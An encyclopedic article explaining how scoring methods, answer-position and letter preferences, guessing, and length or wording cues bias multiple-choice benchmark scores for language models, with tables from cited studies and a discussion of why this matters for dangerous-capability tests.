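# Biases in language model benchmarks and how they distort reported capability

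## What a benchmark score is and how it can mislead

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks are mostly questions, and the main result is the percentage the model gets right. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and safety researchers use them to judge what a model could help someone do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) observes that AI researchers mostly report such results as if they were the same as ability. For example, if a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, people take it to be good at mathematics.

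The percentage also depends on the wording and layout of the questions, how the model was run, and how its answers were graded. Some of these factors shift scores in the same direction every time. This is bias in the statistical sense, not prejudice.

Most of the evidence on these biases comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) trace the format to a 1914 reading test for Kansas schoolchildren and explain that it spread because machines could mark it. AI researchers also like it because it is easy to mark. Balepur et al. found that 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on its GPT-4 model were multiple-choice. They estimate that only about 7% of requests to ChatGPT ask it to judge or compare existing text, which is the closest ordinary use comes to picking an option.

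### From question to score

For example, ARC-Easy, a collection of real school science questions, includes a question about what Earth's core is mainly composed of. The options are A, basalt; B, iron; C, magma; D, quartz. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example. The answer key, the list of correct options for the whole test, has B for this question. The other three options are distractors, wrong answers meant to look plausible to someone who half understands the subject.

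An evaluator turns this into a prompt made up of the question, the lettered options on separate lines, and the word "Answer:" at the end, often with a few solved examples in front to show the pattern. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The evaluator can then choose among several ways to get an answer from those probabilities.

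The way to score a multiple-choice question that takes the least compute is to look up the probabilities of only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and count the most probable as the model's answer. If B is correct and gets 0.2 while the other letters get 0.05 each, the model earns the point, even if an irrelevant word got 0.5 and the model would have written that word if its output were unrestricted. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and ran a popular public ranking of them, works through such a case in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* and remarks that restricting the options this way may help weaker models too much. The problem is worse with instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the letter probabilities with the text these models went on to write and found that the two often disagreed heavily,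 especially on sensitive topics where a model is likely to refuse. A model can therefore be scored as choosing B when its written response declines to answer.

Evaluators can instead let the model write a response and extract the letter from the text. This is common with the leading commercial models, partly because several of their makers do not provide token probabilities. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models on exam questions in 91 languages. They told each model to reason freely and then put its letter inside a marked tag. At first they accepted only a correctly formed tag. After looking at the models' responses, they added fallbacks for other formats, such as a bare letter or a letter followed by text. A response that fits none of the patterns scores zero, like a wrong answer, and they acknowledge that the method may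 measure skill at following instructions as well as knowledge. Another option is to have a second model extract the letter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes using a small OpenAI model for this, with pattern matching as a backup.

Cloze scoring does away with the letters. The evaluator puts each option in turn after "Answer:", without showing the others, and computes the probability the model gives to that text. Long options suffer under this method, since the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and each of those is below one. Evaluators therefore adjust. Writing *q* for the question and *a* for an option, two common adjustments are

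- ln P(*a* | *q*) ÷ number of tokens in *a*
- ln [ P(*a* | *q*) ÷ P(*a* | "Answer:") ]

The second compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:", so that a phrase gets no credit for being common. Adjusting the scores can change which option wins. If a one-token option has a log-probability of −2 and a three-token option has −4.5, the shorter one wins without adjustment, but the longer one wins per token, with −1.5 against −2. Cloze scoring also cannot deal properly with options such as "none of the above". Evaluators use it mainly for small models and models early in training, many of which cannot yet handle lettered options.

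Finally, the evaluator can remove the options, let the model answer in its own words, and check the answer against a reference. "Mostly iron, with some nickel" should pass, so a person or a program has to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. When a second model does the checking, the method is called answer matching. Some questions can't be converted this way, and even the one about Earth's core needs rewording because it contains the phrase "which of the following".

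These choices can change a score substantially. After readers noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower on Hugging Face's ranking than in the LLaMA paper, Hugging Face ran three versions of MMLU, a widely used test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. One version required the model to write the letter of the right answer. Another compared the probabilities the model gave to the four letters. The third, which the ranking had been using, compared the probabilities of each letter together with the full text of its option.

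| Model | Letter written by the model | Most probable of four letters | Most probable letter plus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |

Falcon-40B comes last of these three models under two of the methods and first under the other. Gu and colleagues collected a similar case from published results on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B performed almost equally under cloze scoring, at 59.4% and 60.2%. With lettered options and the same number of solved examples in the prompt, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%. A reader who saw only the cloze scores would have concluded that Llama3-8B, the newer model, was no better at these questions.

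### Chance level and the correction for it

A program that picks blindly among four options gets a quarter of them right. This is the chance level, one divided by the number of options, and it makes raw percentages look better than they are. The chance-corrected score takes it out:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A model that scores 55% on a four-option test has a corrected score of (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.40, or 40%. If the model knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses blindly at the other 60, it gets 15 of those right on average, for a total of 55. On a two-option test, the same 55% becomes 10%. Hugging Face applied this formula to scores in its ranking, and its page *Scores Normalization* gives an example in which a raw score of 60% on four options becomes 46.67%.

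The correction for guessing does not change the ranking of models on a single test. It matters when someone averages scores from tests with different numbers of answer options, or wants to know how far above chance a model scores.

The correction for guessing removes only the part of a score due to blind luck. Test-takers can fall somewhere between knowing an answer and guessing blindly. On four-option questions, a model that can always rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two scores 50% raw and 33% corrected without being sure of a single answer. A model that guesses well from hints in the options also keeps all of its advantage. Scores below chance are informative too, because a model can only fall far below 25% by doing something systematic. The formula makes these scores negative, but Hugging Face's ranking replaced negative scores with zero, which hides the evidence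 of systematic behavior.

### Random error and bias

The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions that could have been asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true accuracy normally lies within about two standard errors of the score. For a score of 55%, that is roughly 10 percentage points either way with 100 questions, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

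Bias does not shrink in this way. The model in the earlier example can answer 40 questions in a hundred without guessing. Among the other 60, the longest option might be correct 40% of the time instead of 25%. Test writers can easily create such a length cue by accident, because a correct statement often needs qualifying. If the model guesses by always picking the longest option, it gets 24 of the 60 right and scores 64%, or 52% after correction for chance, although it can still answer only 40% without guessing. With ten thousand more questions from the same writers, the 64% would be more precise, but the error would remain.

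Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, report an extreme real case. They tested SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, on 2,000 HaluEval questions, each with a correct answer and a made-up one to choose between. The model scored 97.5% when the correct answer was always listed first and 0.5% when it was always listed second. Cloze scoring gave 47.6%. With 2,000 questions, random error accounts for a couple of points at most. The model was choosing the first option almost every time, and its average over the two orders, 49%, is about what random guessing would get.

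Biases sometimes cancel when the same test compares two models, or two versions of one model. Abbas and colleagues write the measured change as the true change plus the change in the measuring instrument's error. Equal error in both versions can make a real difference look smaller, but only error that differs between the versions can create a false difference or reverse the sign of a real one. They studied quantization, which means storing a model's internal numbers with fewer bits to save memory. For a larger SmolLM2 model on the same HaluEval questions, 4-bit quantization raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they averaged the log-probabilities over each option's tokens. When they summed the log-probabilities instead, the change was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from noise. With lettered options in the original order, accuracy fell by 13.6 points. A study using only one of these methods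 would have reported that method's result as the effect of quantization.

Whether an error counts as random or as bias can depend on what the evaluator repeats. Prompt wording is the standard example. If an evaluator uses a single wording, its effect stays in the score no matter how many questions the test has, but an evaluator who averages results over many wordings can treat the effect as random error and reduce it. Gu and colleagues cap large tests at 1,000 questions because other sources of variation, such as prompt format, would generally outweigh the precision gained from more. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) reports that, in experiments on data calibrated to Hugging Face's leaderboard, the reported winner was truly the best model in 0 to 58% of cases when the prompts varied.

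### Construct validity and three kinds of fault

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, since nobody can observe intelligence or extraversion directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Just over half of the articles they reviewed included any evidence of construct validity.

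It can break in different places, and arguments about benchmarks often go wrong because people mix them up.

A test can be flawed in its questions or its answer key. The key may be wrong, two options may both be right, or the correct option may always come first. Any test-taker, human or model, who notices such a pattern can exploit it. Fixing these flaws means rewriting or rearranging the test.

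A model's tendencies persist from one test to the next. Some models, for instance, pick the first option when unsure or favour a particular letter. How much this distorts a score depends on the test. SmolLM2-135M reached 97.5% because it favoured one of two positions and the correct answers were mostly in that position. If the correct answers had been evenly split between the positions, the same habit would have produced a score near 50%, which is what guessing would give.

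An accurate score can still lead to an unjustified claim. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so even accurate results would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* identifies another unjustified inference, from a model's scores when tested through a programming interface to the performance of the chatbot the public uses. Correcting the questions would not solve either problem; evaluators would have to narrow the claim or run a different test.

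### Why tests of dangerous knowledge raise the stakes

Developers and governments also test models, ideally before public release, for knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, above all with biological weapons. Several developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Nobody can test that ability by letting people try to build a weapon, so testers often use written questions instead, such as those in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test.

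If a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities is too high, the developer may delay a harmless model or block legitimate questions from biologists and doctors. Repeated false alarms also make later warnings easier to dismiss. A score that is too low can lead the developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it on their own computers, the release can't be undone.

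A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability, so readers can't correct it by always adjusting in the same direction. Lucky guesses and options that give away the answer raise scores, while refusals lower them. If a model refuses every question on a four-option test and the evaluator extracts letters from its text, the model scores 0%. That is 25 points below the average score from blind guessing, even though the model may be able to answer every question correctly.

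## Preference for certain answer positions and letters

An ARC-Easy question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, correctly answers A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotated the options so that heat moved to B, then C, then D. The model still answered A each time, which now meant electrical, solar and light. In these rotations, heat got between 32% and 44% of the probability shared among the four letters, which is above an even 25% share, but the option at A always got more.

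This behavior could come from position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, or from label bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or symbol. Ordinary prompts always label the first option A, so a model that favors the first option gives the same answers as one that favors the letter A. The difference matters for fixing the problem because changing the labels does not remove position bias.

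### Moving the correct answer

The simplest test for either bias is to put the correct answer to every question at A and run the whole benchmark, then do the same with B, C and D. The questions and options stay the same, so a model that answers based only on their content should get about the same score each time.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran this test on MMLU with the models of the time in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated it with 11 other models in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. The first three rows below come from Zheng and colleagues, and the last three from Alzahrani and colleagues.

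| Model | Original order | All correct at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 46.4% | 30.8% | 69.4% | 50.1% | 28.2% |
| Yi-34B | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |

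LLaMA-30B trails GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points when the answers are in their original order, but leads by 3 points when every correct answer is at A. Llama2-7B scores below chance when the correct answers are all at D.

The preferred position varies between models. Llama2-7B does best when the correct answer is at A, while its chat version, the same model with further training, does badly there and best at B. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of one family trained on the same data, which suggests that the preference doesn't come simply from some letters being correct more often in that data. They suspect a combination of causes, including the order of the training data and the size of the model.

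Alzahrani and colleagues found that small format changes, such as fixing the position of the correct answer or replacing the answer letters with rare symbols, could move a model up or down by as many as eight places in a ranking of 11 models.

### Telling letters from positions

Moving an answer changes both its letter and its position, so this test can show that a model has a preference but not whether it is for the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two with two more experiments. They measured the bias by computing the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then calculating the standard deviation of the four accuracies. A model that does equally well on every letter gets 0.

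In the first experiment, the researchers shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom and a preference for the top of the list would no longer favor A. If position were the main cause, the imbalance between letters should have mostly disappeared, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU it fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. In the second experiment, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option, and the imbalance fell to 1.0. They concluded that the main cause was label bias, which they call token bias, and that position bias was present but irregular. In LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, a good deal of imbalance remained without the letters. In Llama-2-70B, it grew slightly on MMLU, which suggests that the two biases had been partly canceling each other.

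Removing the letters in the second experiment also changed how the models answered, which could account for some of the improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out a whole option, and the researchers scored the open models by the probability of each option's text instead of the probability of its letter.

Alzahrani and colleagues also doubted the first experiment. When they shuffled options together with their letters, the change in imbalance varied so much between models that they considered the test inconclusive about position bias. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no customary order and shuffled those. The models still showed a bias, which changed unpredictably. The two studies are good evidence of label bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo but weak evidence for any general rule about language models. PriDe, a correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, estimates how much a model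 favors each letter and divides that out, whether the preference comes from the letter or its usual position.

### When the bias changes the average

A strong preference can leave the total score untouched. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions on a four-option test. On the other half it picks A 60% of the time and splits the remaining 40% evenly among B, C and D, so each of those gets 13.3%. Its expected score is

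accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*k*A *g*A + *k*B *g*B + *k*C *g*C + *k*D *g*D)

where each *k* is the share of correct answers at that letter and each *g* is the share of the model's guesses that go there.

| Where the answer key puts the correct answers | Score | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter at each letter | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 40% at A, 20% at each other letter | 66.0% | 54.7% |
| All at A | 80.0% | 73.3% |
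| All at B | 56.7% | 42.2% |

With a balanced key, every *k* is 0.25. The guesses add up to 1, so the sum in brackets is 0.25 however the model distributes them. Extra correct guesses on questions where the answer is A are offset by fewer correct guesses on the others. The chance-corrected score is then 50%, which matches the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. If 40% of the answers are at A, the same model's corrected score is almost 5 points higher.

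In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) built a test of 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams and found that some models avoided answering D. The correct answers were spread almost evenly across the four positions, so the models' ordinary scores were very close to their average over four runs, one with the correct answer at each position.

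The formula is too simple because it treats every question as either known or unknown. Phi-3-mini partly favored "heat" but still answered A. When a preference for a letter overrides partial knowledge like this, the model loses points. A balanced key prevents the model from gaining points through the placement of the answers, but it doesn't restore the points lost this way.

Some answer keys are unbalanced, and the growing use of language models to write test questions could make this worse. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. LLaMA models favored A in two of the tasks, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models towards B and C. Almost all of them used D too rarely. If nobody reshuffles the options in such a test, a model that prefers the same positions when answering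 gets a higher score than its knowledge justifies. Reshuffling is easy for most questions, but it breaks options such as "both A and B". Alzahrani and colleagues had to check three MMLU subjects by hand before they could shuffle them safely.

### How much bias newer models show

The models in the first table are old. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the answer-moving test on eight newer ones, from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. They gave each model all of MMLU, about 14,000 questions, four times, with the correct answer fixed at A, B, C and D in turn. They measured the spread, which is the highest of the four accuracies minus the lowest. The model in the worked example above would have a spread of 80 − 56.7 = 23.3 points.

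Each model was tested with four kinds of prompt. It either answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and it saw either no solved examples or five. The table gives the spread in percentage points. For these results, the models' built-in "thinking" modes, which produce long reasoning before an answer, were switched off.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
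|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

A spread can't be negative, so random variation pushes it up. With this many questions, though, chance should rarely account for more than about a point.

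The smallest model is clearly much more biased than the rest, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are much less biased. Among the other models, size explains little of the difference in bias. With direct answers and no examples, Qwen3-235B has a larger spread than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the spread of its predecessor.

Step-by-step reasoning has a more consistent effect. Without examples, it reduced the spread for six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2's unchanged and increased DeepSeek-V3.2's, which had been very low. Three years earlier, Zheng and colleagues had found that the same instruction did little to reduce bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the benefit may depend on how well a model reasons. Thinking mode further reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's already low bias, and DeepSeek-V4 had little bias to begin with. Li and colleagues call thinking models nearly immune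 to position bias, but these two, both from one company, were the only ones they tested on MMLU.

Adding solved examples to the prompt can widen the spread in accuracy between answer positions. Five examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's spread from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and almost all of the drop in accuracy occurred when the correct answer moved from A to B. GPT-5.2's spread was largest, at 8.1 points, when the prompt included five examples with worked reasoning. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is an uneven distribution of correct letters in the examples.

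A small spread in English doesn't guarantee a small one in other languages. Li and colleagues also tested models on professional translations of MMLU, with 1,425 questions per language and step-by-step prompts. GPT-5.2's spread was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-30B's was 3.4 in English, 18.5 in Arabic and 27.5 in Japanese. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. Random variation is larger in these smaller samples and might explain two or three points, but not twenty. If the answer key is unbalanced, a comparison of a model's knowledge across languages could be measuring its preference for certain letters instead.

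### Copying the pattern of the examples

*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) tests how well a model can score from the examples alone. Its NonsenseQA test has 1,000 questions, each a string of 5 to 20 random words, with four options of one to six random words each. The correct option is picked at random, so a model should score about 25% if the test is unbiased.

Researchers gave 13 open models five solved examples of the same kind and then ran the answer-moving test, this time moving the correct answer in the examples as well as in the test question. When the answer to the test question was C, the answers to all five examples were also C. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 95.4% and Nemotron-Cascade-8B 95.2%. The lowest average was 40.3%.

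GPT-OSS openly referred to the example answers in its reasoning and followed their pattern. Qwen3-8B didn't mention them in its written reasoning but averaged 67%, so the pattern was still influencing it. Gemma-3-27B used the pattern only occasionally and averaged 44%.

The paper contradicts itself about the most important comparison. According to its text, every model scored around 25% when the correct answers were in their original random positions, but its results table lists scores between 34% and 99% for that order. No model could get 99% right if the correct answers were random, so that column of the table is probably wrong, though the 95% scores don't depend on it.

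Copying the pattern is sensible in this test because the prompt contains no other information. The experiment shows what models can do with a perfect pattern, but real benchmarks rarely contain one. Nowak and colleagues found a smaller effect on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning with five options, because a model that can answer the question needs the pattern less. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 82.7% when the answers in the examples were in the same position as the test answer, and 73.7% when the examples were left unchanged. Qwen3-14B averaged 86.3% and 83.6%. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, most models fell back to near 25% on the nonsense questions.

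### Stable averages and unstable answers

A balanced answer key protects the average score but doesn't keep individual answers from changing when the options are reordered. To measure how often they change, an evaluator can rotate the options (A B C D, then D A B C, and so on) until each has appeared once in every position. Ok and colleagues use "flip rate" for the share of questions on which the model's choice changes. A choice here means an option's content, not its letter, so a model that answers A in all four orders has changed its choice three times.

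The usual measures of bias can't reveal the flip rate, because they only count how often a model picks each letter. For example, two models could each choose A for 40% of their answers across the four rotations, and B, C and D for 20% each. The first could have a flip rate of 20% and choose A every time on the questions where it flips. The second could have a flip rate of 60% and choose A for half of its answers on those questions, with the rest spread evenly across B, C and D. The second model would be unreliable on three times as many questions as the first, despite having the same letter counts.

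Ok and colleagues prove that this holds in general. On a question where the model always chooses the same option, it picks each letter once, so the question adds no imbalance. The overall imbalance, measured as a standard deviation, therefore exactly equals the flip rate multiplied by the imbalance among the questions that flip.

They measured both factors in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. The better a model did on a test, the less often its answers flipped (rank correlation −0.95). Part of this is arithmetic, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, but a question that flips always produces at least one wrong answer in four. A model that averages 95% on a four-option test can therefore flip on at most 20% of the questions. The rest seems to reflect uncertainty, since the model's top two options had usually been close in probability when its answer changed.

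Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, found that the order of the options can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its average accuracy. In September 2026 they tested JEV, a commercial model that doesn't write text but returns a probability for each answer option in a single step. They gave it the 1,987 questions of WMDP-Cyber, the cyberattack section of the dangerous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, with the options in all four rotations. Average accuracy was about 63% and varied by only 0.8 points between rotations, but JEV's answer changed on 37.4% of the questions.

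Some of that was noise, because JEV can give different answers to the same request. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also sent every question four times unchanged, and 9.2% of the answers changed. That leaves about 28 percentage points attributable to the order of the options. On the biology questions of WMDP, where the model's accuracy was 85%, 10.6% of the answers changed with rotation and 2.4% without.

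The 0.8 points aren't comparable with the spreads that Li and colleagues report, because rotating the options keeps the correct answers spread over the four letters, so gains and losses largely cancel. The answer-moving test puts all the correct answers in the same position, which exposes any preference for a position. JEV does prefer the first option. It chose that option in 34.8% of cases on WMDP-Cyber, although it was correct in only 26.6%. The preference was strong when the model was unsure and absent when it gave its answer a probability of 90% or more.

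Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also separated the effect of the letter from that of position. When they replaced the letters with symbols that have no alphabetical order, JEV still chose the first option 36.1% of the time. When they shuffled the letters, it chose the first position 30.5% of the time and the letter A 31.2%. They conclude that JEV mainly prefers the position and, more weakly, the label. This conclusion depends on the run with symbols, since the shuffled letters alone would suggest two preferences of about equal strength. Either way, JEV differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose bias mostly disappeared when the letters were removed.

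On WMDP-Cyber, 62.5% of the answers that changed when the options were reordered were wrong in the original order, against 21.3% of the answers that stayed the same. Some gap of this kind is bound to appear even if a model has no position preference, because it has only one way to be consistently right and several ways to be wrong. A simulated model with the same accuracy and consistency, and no preference for any position, had an even larger gap.

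It is unclear how far the 37.4% figure generalizes, because it comes from one unusual, closed product and Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares don't extend it to other models of its type. *Maya a1* (2026) deals with the same bias in Laya, another model that chooses among options without writing an answer. Laya's training scripts present options in the order the question lists them unless the user asks for shuffling, so the model can learn a preference for a position directly from its training data. Chatbots work differently, and many reason before they answer, which Li and colleagues found usually reduces the bias.

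The warning about averages applies to any model because it rests on arithmetic. The link between flips and difficulty probably generalizes too, since it appears both in JEV and in the 41 text-writing models that Ok and colleagues tested. But a chatbot that scores 63% on WMDP-Cyber could have a flip rate well above or below 37%. Someone has to rotate the answer options to measure that rate, and until then a single run is weak evidence that the chatbot can answer any particular question.

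## Length and wording that give the answer away

Shuffling the options removes any pattern in the position of the correct answers, but it doesn't change their wording. Question writers have to make the correct option hard to dispute, so they add details and conditions that wrong options don't need. Faculty Focus, a website for college teachers, describes such options as "too long to be wrong".

A medical school's list of *technical item flaws* includes an example question about secondary gain, the psychiatric term for benefits a patient gets from being ill. The correct option has 14 words, while the three wrong ones have three to six, and one contains "never". A student who has never heard of secondary gain could easily pick the right answer.

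Options containing words such as "never" or "always" tend to be wrong, because a single exception makes an absolute statement false, so these words serve as clues. A statement with "may" is much harder to refute. In its guidelines for question writers, NBME (2003), the board behind the US medical licensing exams, warns that experienced test-takers read "may" as a sign that an option is true.

Education researchers call the skill of using such clues test-wiseness. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) explains that questions that resist it are hard to write because the writer has to watch many features at once. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* reviewed questions from 46 university exams and flagged 20.6% of the multiple-choice ones because the correct answer was the longest option. Students seem to benefit a little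 from this flaw. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, they averaged 66% on questions with it and 62% on questions without it, a difference that barely reached statistical significance.

### Auditing a test for cues

The simplest audit counts the questions whose correct option is longer than every other option. If length is unrelated to correctness, this should be about 25% of questions on a four-option test, or slightly less if some options tie for longest. To check a suspicious word, the auditor counts how many of the options containing it are correct, which should also be about a quarter.

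Ermilov (2026), in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, checked 505 questions for length and wording that gave the answer away. GPT-5.2 had written the questions from textbooks and course materials. The prompt included an instruction to make the options similar in length, but the longest option was correct in two of its three example questions. Ermilov corrected the examples and edited the finished questions.

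| Check | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option longer than all others | over 55% | 43.2% |
| Average length of correct options | 86.6 characters | 86.6 characters |
| Average length of distractors | 69.8 characters | 74.0 characters |
| Uses of "always" in correct options | 0 of 49 | word removed |
| Uses of "may" in correct options | 13 of 13 | 13 of 26 |

The repair only partly worked. Ermilov replaced "always" with "invariably", "necessarily", "inherently" and "consistently", but none of these words appears in a correct option. A test-taker who treats them as synonyms can still reject every option that contains one. Always picking the longest option would score at least 43.2%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, or 24% after correction for chance. Ermilov points out that this strategy now fails more often than it succeeds, but the same is true of blind guessing.

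The length cue also complicates comparisons between difficulty levels within the test. The correct option is longest in 55.6% of the questions labeled hard and 40.5% of those labeled medium. Models did worse on the medium questions than on the hard ones, and Ermilov lists the weaker length cue as one possible reason.

*MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) used a different measure on a test about magnetic resonance imaging. In 84.9% of the questions, the correct option was more than 1.3 times as long as the average distractor. This measure has no fixed chance level, but in a four-option question, at most three options can each be that much longer than the average of the other three. If length were unrelated to correctness, the expected share could therefore not exceed 75%, and in practice it would be far lower. The biology questions in WMDP also have a longest-answer cue, discussed in the worked case on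 that test.

### Whether models use the cue

A model may not use a cue even if the test contains it. The models that Ermilov tested picked the longest option on 38% to 47% of the questions. That is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but the longest option was correct on 43.2% of the questions, so a model that knew every answer would pick it that often.

Radau found that all five models were more accurate on questions with an overlong correct option than on those without one, by 8.3 to 20 percentage points. But the comparison covers only the 231 harder questions. If overlong correct options were as common there as in the whole test, only about 35 of these questions lacked one, and a single answer would change accuracy on those 35 by almost 3 points. They might also be harder for other reasons. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 35.5 to 56.1 points in the four models that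 Radau tested this way, but it also removed every other benefit of seeing the options.

An experiment can isolate the effect of length by changing an option's length but not its meaning. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen either the correct option or one wrong option in MMLU questions without adding hints. "Paris", for example, gained a phrase about the city's art and food.

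| Model | One wrong option lengthened | Original | Correct option lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.3% | 60.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6% | 73.7% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.6% | 85.4% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 65.5% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6% | 78.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 76.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 85.2% | 89.7% |

The smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, has a score that swings by 53 points, while GPT-4o's swings by 6. On ARC-Challenge, where Qwen2.5 1.5B gets more of the original questions right, its score swings by only 21 points. This fits the idea that models fall back on length when they are unsure.

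Models seem to favor an option that stands out from the others, not simply a long one. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all three wrong options, the short correct option stood out. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 64.8%, almost the same as on the original questions, and GPT-4o scored 85.6%.

GPT-4o had the correct answers when it rewrote the options, so it could have rewritten correct and incorrect options differently. A manual check of 100 rewritten questions found a problem in only one. The models tested are from 2024 and did not reason step by step, so the size of these effects may differ in current models.

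### Long descriptions of pictures

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested newer models, including two that reason before answering, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to choose the description that matched a photograph. These are the results for birds when the descriptions did not name the species.

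| Model | All options long | All options short | Correct short, wrong long | Correct long, wrong short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 66.0% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

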